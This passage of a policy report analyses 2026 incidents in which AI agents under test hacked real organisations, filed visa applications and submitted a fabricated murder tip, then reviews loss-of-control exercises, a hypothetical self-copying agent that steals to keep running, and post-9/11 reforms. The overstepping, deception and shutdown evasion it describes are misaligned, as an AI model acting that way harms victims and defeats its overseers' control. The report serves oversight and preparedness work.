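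Graham Allison's theory of routines predicts something close to this. The staff had a procedure for website flaws and followed it, and the flaw did need to be fixed regardless of who had found it. But a team that repairs websites has little reason to ask why an agent researching medical spending had broken into one, or what else the same agent had done. Those were questions for the AI Safety Institute, which did not yet know about the breach.

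On 18 September, officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The government needed the company's cooperation to understand the breach and to control news of it.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites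 in Australia. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents took unintended actions.

### Breaches found by looking back

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

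In each test, Anthropic had told the agents to break into a fictional target and said they had no internet access. A mistake in the setup had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. In one case, an agent published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside computers ran it before the registry's security system removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. That fairly describes a model that believed the whole exercise was a simulation, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, since that model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. Under the October guidance, officials would have to decide whether an instruction to attack a fictional company covers an attack on a real one with the same name.

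Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Meta said a "misconfiguration" in a test had let a model reach the internet and hack another company, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

Agents also reached US government systems. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government websites over the summer. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website during testing. No one had hacked the site, and the department processed none of the applications.

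Sources disagree about when the applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), relaying the New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. The 19 applications therefore went unreported for more than 13 months by the first account, or for between five and ten weeks by the second.

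In a smaller incident on 18 July, an Anthropic model under test found a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. The site's spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The day before, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, had assured the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities of such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner".

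The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, responded to the visa case on 9 October by stating that companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said, but PJ Media noted that the statement did not specify any penalty. Jay Clayton, the task force's chairman, later said that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the task force cited Anthropic as its source for saying the activity had stopped.

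Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The task force's warning may still carry weight because AI companies want good relations with the White House, but it is weaker than an order that a court would enforce.

### How long it took

The table compares the incidents for which the companies or victims have given enough detail. Australian events have Australian dates.

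| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When a government heard | Who responded for the public, and with what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | The victim | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | A White House adviser monitored events |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a review | By 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia closed its own portal; the signals directorate asked OpenAI for details |
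| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review | 24 July | Anthropic's July account describes no notice | The same account describes no official response |
| Visa applications | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | Anthropic | Probably between July and October | 8 October | The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic to help; it named no penalty |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, after a spam filter had blocked it | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police, after the event |

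A delay has two parts: the time before the developer learns what its agent did, and the time before it tells the victim.

| Case | Days until the developer knew | Further days until it told the victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 85 to 114 | 3 | 88 to 117 |
| False murder tip | 72 | 9 | 81 |

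In all four cases the first part of the delay was longer. This matters for proposals to make companies report within 72 hours, because the deadline would start only when a company knows there is something to report. A 72-hour limit would have cut at least 26 days from the Medicare delay and six from the Philadelphia one. It would have changed nothing for Hugging Face and almost nothing for Anthropic's breaches. Only closer monitoring of agents while they run would have shortened the rest of the delays.

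These delays seem fairly typical. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the problem. Its median also leaves out incidents that companies have not yet found or disclosed. Any that come to light later will have taken longer, so the true median is probably higher than 70 days.

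### Who investigated

The developers did most of the investigating. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 specialised chips and its own models to read them. Kwon said the review would go back to November 2025. A government agency might be able to fund such a search, but it would need the records the company holds.

OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The two groups' 91-page analysis was longer than OpenAI's own report. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the alert of 27 June, when staff advised against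 stopping the test, or the events of 19 July inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI itself is reviewing how it handled the warnings.

Unlike the 9/11 Commission, METR and Redwood worked at the invitation of the organisation they were investigating. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. That would be a better arrangement, but it would also be voluntary.

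Members of Congress held hearings and asked questions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees soon after the July announcement. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington, a reporter asked him whether his company's agents might have hacked other systems too. He said, "I mean there could be, yeah" (The Free Press Journal, *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*). Later in the year, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, testified to two House subcommittees about three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he asked Congress to "shore up our institutions".

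The FTC is also investigating AI developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September. The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September, according to the Associated Press, despite Hugging Face's report to law enforcement. It may have opened one without saying so. CISA's role is less clear, since neither OpenAI's statement of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions CISA, the FBI or any other US agency taking part in the response.

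In Spain, by contrast, the data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). European law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data whatever the cause, so the regulator does not first have to settle whether a criminal was behind the agent. But its mandate depends on personal data being involved, so an attack that took only software or machine passwords might fall outside it.

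### Whether the developers were the owners

One can read this record as showing that AI developers are already responsible for the problem. They had the logs, understood the agents and could turn them off. Anthropic found breaches that the victims had missed. It began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement, so it learned of the danger from another company faster than the Australian government informed its own AI Safety Institute. On this view, an agency's main job is to receive the companies' findings and check that they keep looking for breaches.

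The victims also contained some of the incidents. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own servers, the software registry removed the malicious package, and the Philadelphia website blocked the false tip. By the time anyone noticed the Medicare breach, there was no sign of continuing access, so there was nothing left to stop. Government agencies contained fewer incidents than the developers did.

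The other reading is that the companies' cooperation has hidden a gap. As owners, the developers clearly had the power to act, but it is much less clear that they had to, because they decided for themselves when to stop a test, whom to tell and how much to publish. They have answered for their failures to some extent, in hearings, in a lawsuit and in the press, but mainly for failures they had reported themselves.

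The second reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI's handling of the June alert shows why the power to stop an agent is not enough. The staff on call worked for the company that wanted the test results, and no one outside it had to approve their advice to let the test run. They might have given the same advice with an inspector watching. But an outside body would at least have had to ask what the agents were saying to one another, a question that did not reach OpenAI's leaders in time.

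In June, over a different issue, the US Commerce Department required a licence for exporting or transferring some of Anthropic's most powerful models, with penalties for disobeying, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to comply, and Tom's Hardware reported that one model was unavailable for 18 days. So the government can act quickly when it has a suitable law. But this measure targeted foreign access, and a rule about transferring models would not obviously stop a company from testing one on its own computers, which is how most of the breaches started.

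This account rests on a few cases, and fairly favorable ones. Most are public because the developers chose to publish them, so they provide little evidence about companies that looked and kept quiet, or never looked. The harm was also minor. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and the most serious breach that Anthropic reported exposed passwords and a few hundred rows of a company's data. With more at stake, lawyers might advise a company to disclose less. The developers could also still shut their systems down, although OpenAI needed ten days after the July alert to find the last version it wanted to stop.

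Hugging Face's experience between 16 and 20 July suggests what can happen when the developer has not come forward. The company had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was running the agents. Meanwhile, the agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they broke further into its systems. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing stolen credentials. If OpenAI had deleted the files, or had been a small firm with no security team, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

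A case from December raises the same difficulty. The AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to obtain credentials for its cloud computing account, and related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a criminal sent the agent, the case belongs to the FBI. If nobody did, the company running the agent would be the first place to look for an explanation, and the victims would need a way to identify that company.

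## Exercises and expert studies of losing control of an AI system

In the AI breaches of 2026, the developers could still switch their agents off. No government is publicly known to have dealt with an AI system that its developer could not stop, so there are no emails or logs, like those from the Medicare breach, to show who would take charge. Planners have turned to exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and to expert judgement.

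Planners for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics work in similar ways because they must prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on all three fields to examine how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, including a loss of control.

Exercises can expose gaps in government procedures, but they cannot show how likely a disaster is, because their designers have already decided that it happens. If several people who have run government departments look for a procedure and cannot find one, either it does not exist or the people who would need it have never heard of it. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise was useful in this way.

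### RAND's Robot Insurgency game

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs games about AI emergencies. Rich Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. The scenario closest to hostile action by an AI system is called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it that began in spring 2025.

The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator playing the national security adviser chaired the meeting. The game lasted two hours and required no preparation. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players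 learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason.

Most of what the players wanted to do depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was an AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could not mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. The players found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

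The October 2026 guidance also sorts incidents by cause, so it creates a smaller version of this difficulty. RAND's players were at least told the cause in a briefing after a week of game time.

In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the machines and infrastructure most at risk, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and any shutdown would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran those systems. In the second half they also wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They asked for rules of engagement, which had also been missing in Clarke's exercise.

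Smith and colleagues describe no argument over which department was in charge. The format left little room for one, because all the players sat on the same committee, under a chairman, and advised the same president. They disagreed over what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Although authority is fairly clear at the top of government, it is much less clear which agency would have to call a company and tell it to disconnect its servers. The players said only that they were unsure of the right mechanism for doing this.

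Of the 50 people who played, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, but the third had only one among its twelve players. Players worried about attribution and shutdowns in every run, including the one with only officials, so these concerns deserve to be taken seriously. Many players also thought that an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, but this is weaker evidence because the designers had decided that the agents would already be all over the world.

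### Other exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a game that the think tank ran at a symposium in Washington in April 2025. Players acting as the CIA, the State Department and other bodies received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, though he doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The organisers mention "divergent priorities" and "institutional blind spots" among the players, but do not record which agency, if any, took the lead.

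*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. No one had agreed beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding to the attacks. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model.

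These attackers were human, so the missing threshold is not limited to AI systems that act alone. The exercise also raised a problem with giving the whole threat to one agency. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. The FAA's two duties towards the aviation industry had conflicted in a similar way.

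RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on games about a foreign attack, makes the most direct request for someone to be in charge. It recommends that the government "designate clear leads" for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. In seven of the games, players faced a Chinese campaign that exploited Americans' distrust of AI and led to attacks on data centres and similar sites. CISA's two exercises were also closer to conventional security work. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the agency planned to use the lessons from them in a playbook for companies, federal agencies and foreign partners.

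AI companies also rehearse, but privately. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on their preparations in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through cases in which a rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, power or water. They also considered how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI said that its scenarios were not predictions. The agencies that would have to work with these companies cannot use the results in their own planning unless the companies share them.

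### When an incident becomes an emergency

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how developers and governments would detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system. A year before the European exercises, they had already found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

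The report's summary makes twelve recommendations. Developers should prepare ways to contain their systems, and write and practise procedures for escalating an incident. Governments should track computing resources, agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control, and consider making companies report AI risks and incidents. The summary assigns these jobs to kinds of organisation, not to particular agencies, which is natural in advice meant for more than one government. But it leaves developers to prepare containment measures and does not say who should take over if those fail.

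Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to separate minor incidents from national ones. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, better known as the "Loss of Control Playbook", ranked scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence on how hard it is to stop. They reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, and sorted them into three degrees:

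- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control can cause great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between the first two comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set an economic threshold for events of national importance. Stix and colleagues put the boundary at about $1.4 billion on their chart. Judging by what the companies and victims have disclosed, the breaches of 2026 were all deviations.

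This threshold is a sensible way to sort events afterwards, and federal planners already know it, but it would be a poor trigger for a response. Nobody knows in the first hours what an incident will cost, and officials who waited for losses of $1.4 billion would give the AI system time to spread. Australian officials, for example, rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact before they had asked OpenAI for more context.

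Stix and colleagues also call for "easy-to-enact emergency response plans", but their executive summary does not assign the plans to any agency. Much of their practical advice is for organisations that use AI. They advise these organisations to consider what a system could access and do, and to give it only the permissions it needs for its task.

### Who would give the warning

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) proposed using indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use, to watch for loss of control. Analysts list the signs of danger in advance and then look for them, as in the four-step method against surprise attack.

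The method was meant for companies and policymakers to use, but the executive summary does not recommend that a government agency monitor the risk. IST promised to keep monitoring it over the following months. That is useful, but a think tank cannot demand a company's logs, and no official has to act when IST raises the warning level. The project also depended on foundation funding, so the monitoring could stop if the funding ended.

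### Costly and impossible recovery

Researchers have written far more about preventing a loss of control than about what to do after one. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) addresses the second question. It uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher argued that a response plan is pointless if recovery is impossible, so governments should invest beforehand in making recovery possible, even if costly, for example by giving people physical controls that can shut down energy infrastructure quickly.

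For cases where recovery is possible, Gruetzemacher distinguished accidents from hostile action by an AI system. If several AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them, as regulators halt a stock market. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, officials need increasingly drastic measures. They might first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks, and finally cut off the power, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. They would also have to find any dormant copies of the system before turning everything back on.

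Some of the circuit breakers would be emergency shutdowns by regulators, and the drastic measures would need "national security-level" approval. Gruetzemacher's executive summary does not name the regulators or the official who would give that approval.

His framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, and he argued that a response should still work if both go badly. This may be true of automatic circuit breakers, which need no diagnosis, but it is less plausible for the other responses, because officials would have to know whether they faced an accident or an adversary before choosing between the two kinds of response. RAND's players had similar trouble telling whether they faced China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

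### How much the agreement is worth

The researchers largely agree that governments and companies must prepare before an emergency, and that governments would depend on AI companies for information. They disagree about what counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues would include the Hugging Face breach as a mild case, whereas Gruetzemacher's definition covers only catastrophes. Gruetzemacher also thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now without losing much political support, but players in two of RAND's four games raised concerns about the security and civil-rights effects of building shutdown switches into large numbers of products, and about getting so many companies to cooperate.

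The studies are also less independent than they look. RAND published several of them, and Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both the July 2025 report and the European exercises. Gruetzemacher built on work by RAND and Apollo, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite both. These researchers could all make the same mistake, as agencies that rely on the same sources can.

Most of the authors work for organisations that want governments to prepare, and people who specialise in preparedness rarely conclude that it is sufficient. The donors behind RAND's games include Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long warned about the dangers of AI, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

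The claims about likelihood need the most caution. Stix and colleagues gave no numerical estimate of the risk, but still argued that society would almost certainly face a threat of this kind eventually. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a national priority, which is a judgement about what matters, not evidence that the chance is 5%. The finding that there is no agreed threshold is better supported. Officials in Europe encountered this problem themselves, and US agencies were still working out how to score an incident's severity in October 2026.

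### An AI system that its developer cannot stop

Suppose a Californian company gives an AI agent a budget and the job of finding cheap computing power. The agent copies itself, including the model that drives it, to servers it rents in the United States, Ireland, India, Brazil and Japan. It opens accounts the developer does not know about, and the copies steal passwords and money to pay the rent. The developer turns off its own machines, but the copies keep running on the rented servers.

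This case is invented, and Matt Tait's point about supercomputers makes it unlikely for the largest models. A smaller model could run in more places.

The table shows whom the main recommendations of the studies, and the design of RAND's game, would put in charge of each function.

| Function | Who would do it | What has no named owner |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: IST, by its own choice | Acting on the warning |
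| Detection | Somani and colleagues: developers, with governments tracking computing resources | Connecting the thefts in five countries |
| Decision | Smith and colleagues: the president, on the advice of senior officials; Gruetzemacher: an unnamed national-security authority | Ordering a private cloud company to disconnect a customer |
| Action | Somani and colleagues: developers | Taking over when the developer has failed |
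| Accounting afterwards | Somani and colleagues: companies, if governments make them report | Investigating the whole incident |

Detection could take weeks. Each cloud company would see a new customer who paid on time, and the victims would report thefts to their own police, who would look for a human thief. The developer might recognise its own model, but only if someone showed it a copy. Safety engineers are not much better prepared for such cases. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used an established method that treats accidents as failures of control, but left the analysis of systems without a single controller to later work.

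Once officials understood the situation, they would have to decide whether to act immediately or wait for the other countries. If the US government persuaded American companies to disconnect their servers first, the copies abroad could use the time to move, so someone would have to set one time for all five countries to disconnect. Gruetzemacher noted that governments would otherwise have to violate one another's sovereignty, but he left international politics out of his framework. RAND's players wanted diplomatic plans ready in advance for the same reason, and they also wanted a private channel to China.

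Unlike in Landau's case for overlap, every country has to succeed here, because a single surviving copy could spread again. If each of the five governments independently has a 90% chance of getting its servers disconnected in time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 90% overall, each would need about a 98% chance.

Disconnecting the servers would be easier than finding them, since cloud companies routinely cut off customers. The companies would need a list of the accounts running the AI system, and officials would have to keep looking for copies missing from the list.

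Working out what had happened would be harder. Each country's police would hold records of the thefts in that country, and the cloud companies would have the account records. The developer would be best placed to explain why the agent had copied itself, but it would be facing lawsuits in five countries.

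## Reorganisation after 2001 and the current proposals for AI

After September 2001 the United States reorganised much of its government to deal with a threat that no agency had been responsible for. Within about three years Congress created a new department, a Director of National Intelligence over all the intelligence agencies, and a legal basis for a national counterterrorism centre. Several of the current proposals for AI follow similar designs, and one would put the Director of National Intelligence in charge, so the results of the earlier reforms are relevant to them.

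### What the 9/11 Commission recommended

In *How to Do It?*, the last chapter of its 2004 report, the Commission recommended a National Counterterrorism Center, a single director for intelligence, a shared information network, stronger oversight by Congress, and improvements to the FBI and homeland defence.

The 9/11 Commission distinguished cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. When they act jointly, people from different agencies define the problem and plan together from the start. A shortage of experts was also a practical reason for joint work. By 2004, CIA headquarters housed two units that analysed terrorism, the Defense and Homeland Security departments each had another, and the FBI was building its own.

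The chapter uses an invented case to explain how the new centre would work:

1. The NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur.
2. Analysts at the centre, including some from the NSA, work out who he is and where he may go next.
3. The centre's planners assign tasks to the CIA overseas, Homeland Security at the border and the FBI inside the country.
4. Each agency carries out its task under its own commanders. An agency head who objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council and the President.
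5. The centre follows the case, changes the plan as needed and turns what it learns into a warning.

This resembles the case of Khalid al Mihdhar, but with a manager who would plan operations without commanding them. The Commission wanted the centre's head to have a say in choosing the officials who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere, so that other agencies would not ignore the centre.

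The new intelligence director would also need power. The head of the CIA did not control the other agencies' budgets, could not hire or fire most of their senior managers, and could not set common standards for their staff and computers.

### What Congress built

Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security before the Commission reported. The November 2002 law merged 22 agencies and offices with about 180,000 employees, including the Customs Service, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the new airport security agency. It left out the FBI and the CIA, which had held most of the leads in 2001.

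The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, passed in December 2004, created the Director of National Intelligence and wrote into law the National Counterterrorism Center, which President Bush had ordered that August. Both were weaker than the Commission had wanted. The Director had more influence over budgets than the head of the CIA had held, but the act also protected the existing powers of department heads, and the Pentagon kept the NSA. The centre's head became responsible for joint planning but did not get the proposed say over senior appointments in other agencies.

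Congress changed its own organisation least. In 2004 the leaders of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and one witness told the Commission that this might be the biggest obstacle to the department's success. In 2011 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank where the Commission's former leaders were tracking progress on the Commission's recommendations, put the number at more than 100.

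### The Christmas Day bombing attempt

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it approached Detroit. Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had given him a bomb to wear in his underwear. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria in November, worried that extremists in Yemen were influencing his son. The embassy reported the conversation, but a misspelling of the son's name led the State Department to believe he had no valid US visa. The National Counterterrorism Center entered him in its main database of suspects, but nobody put him on the much shorter lists of people to search or keep off flights.

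The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the summary of its inquiry in May 2010. It listed 14 points of failure, among them these:

- The State Department did not revoke his visa.
- The CIA did not send reports to all of its offices that needed them, and one office searched for his name too narrowly to find important ones.
- FBI analysts could not open some critical reports because of a wrongly configured computer profile.
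- The NSA had information that partly identified him but did not nominate him for the watchlist.
- Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center did not connect the reports, and its watchlisting office did not look for more.
- Analysts concentrated on threats to Americans in Yemen and paid less attention to a possible attack at home.

The last item repeats the 2001 presumption that al Qaeda would strike overseas. Much else had improved since 2001, when the CIA kept the news of Mihdhar's visa to itself. A White House review in January 2010 concluded that analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could have seen the relevant reports. The review noted that the two had overlapping duties by design, to give extra protection. Martin Landau had recommended this kind of redundancy, but both sets of analysts missed the same man. The Senate committee found that no agency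 saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, even though the National Counterterrorism Center had existed for five years.

This was one case, well known because the system failed, and there is no comparable public list of leads that the centre handled well. The reports on Abdulmutallab were also fragments among a great many others, and he had spent only a few months with the group in Yemen. Still, the attempt was a fair test of the design. It had the main features of the Commission's hypothetical example (a suspect abroad, information in several agencies and a journey to the United States), and again nobody was managing the case.

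The most relevant reform was quite small and did not require another department. The centre set up teams to pursue thin leads, which had been neglected and might otherwise have remained no one's responsibility.

Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, resigned in the same month as the Senate report. He had lost a dispute with the CIA over who would choose the top American intelligence representative in each foreign country. Five years after Congress created the post, the director still could not count on prevailing in disputes with the CIA, which he was supposed to oversee.

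### Later audits and the case for merging agencies

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the new Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003. It narrowed the entry as the department improved, but parts of the department's financial and computer management were still listed in 2025. The auditors added the sharing of terrorism information, one of the main faults of 2001, in 2005 and removed it in 2017. They therefore judged that the government had repaired this fault, which took about 15 years.

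Other reviews were harsher. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed about a year of reporting, from 2009 and 2010, by "fusion centres", the state and local offices that Homeland Security supported to pool information about threats. It found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department disputed the findings, and the sample does not show how useful the centres were in later years. But setting up the centres had evidently not guaranteed that anyone would use them to share useful information.

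In 2005, Hurricane Katrina exposed another drawback of the reorganisation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had been independent until it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which gave priority to terrorism. Critics blamed the merger for part of the agency's poor response to the flooding of New Orleans. Bad leadership and weak local planning also contributed, and in 2006 Congress decided to strengthen the agency within the department instead of removing it.

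Merging two agencies has real advantages when they do much the same work. One superior can settle their disputes, scarce experts can work together, and Congress knows whom to question. But a merger takes years of managers' attention, the merged offices keep many of their habits, and missions other than the new department's main one may suffer. A merger also moves the boundary between agencies without removing it. The Department of Homeland Security brought the border agencies together, but the FBI stayed outside it and still investigated terrorists inside the country.

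The Commission opposed one popular proposal, a separate domestic intelligence agency. It thought a new agency would distract the officials already working on terrorism, make information sharing harder and complicate legal oversight. The FBI already had 28,000 employees, a network of informants and relationships with local police. The commissioners preferred to build a specialist workforce inside the Bureau, though they worried the Bureau would gradually return to focusing on ordinary crime once its director left.

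The reforms of 2002 to 2010 worked best where someone identified a neglected task and gave it to particular people. Their record is therefore not evidence for either a grand reorganisation or leaving things alone. The AI proposals can be judged partly by whether they identify neglected tasks and assign them to particular people.

### A coordinator: the Super Intelligence Force

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027.

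Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance is a member, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser in 2001, is an outside participant. The group reports to President Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

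The task force has divided its work as follows:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House accord with AI companies, Stan reported.
- Michael is designing a system for AI developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.
- A committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.
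- The President's council of science advisers will write a report on cyber and infrastructure risks, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability".

Hostile action by an AI system would fall mainly under "model control and accountability". So far that subject has been assigned only for study, and nobody has the job of responding to such an incident.

Michael's reporting system has progressed furthest, though its terms have changed. In October Clayton cited the visa applications filed by Anthropic's agents as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. At the 12 November meeting officials discussed national standards for incident reports and ways to let infrastructure companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات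 الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials also asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents, for 12 months and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones.

Aviation offers a good precedent for protecting those who report their mistakes. American pilots can avoid some penalties for accidental mistakes if they report them promptly, and the industry has learned a great deal from their reports. But pilots are individuals reporting on a system that regulators already control. Lawsuits and FTC investigations are among the few outside pressures on AI developers, so broad protection from them would improve detection but somewhat weaken accountability afterwards.

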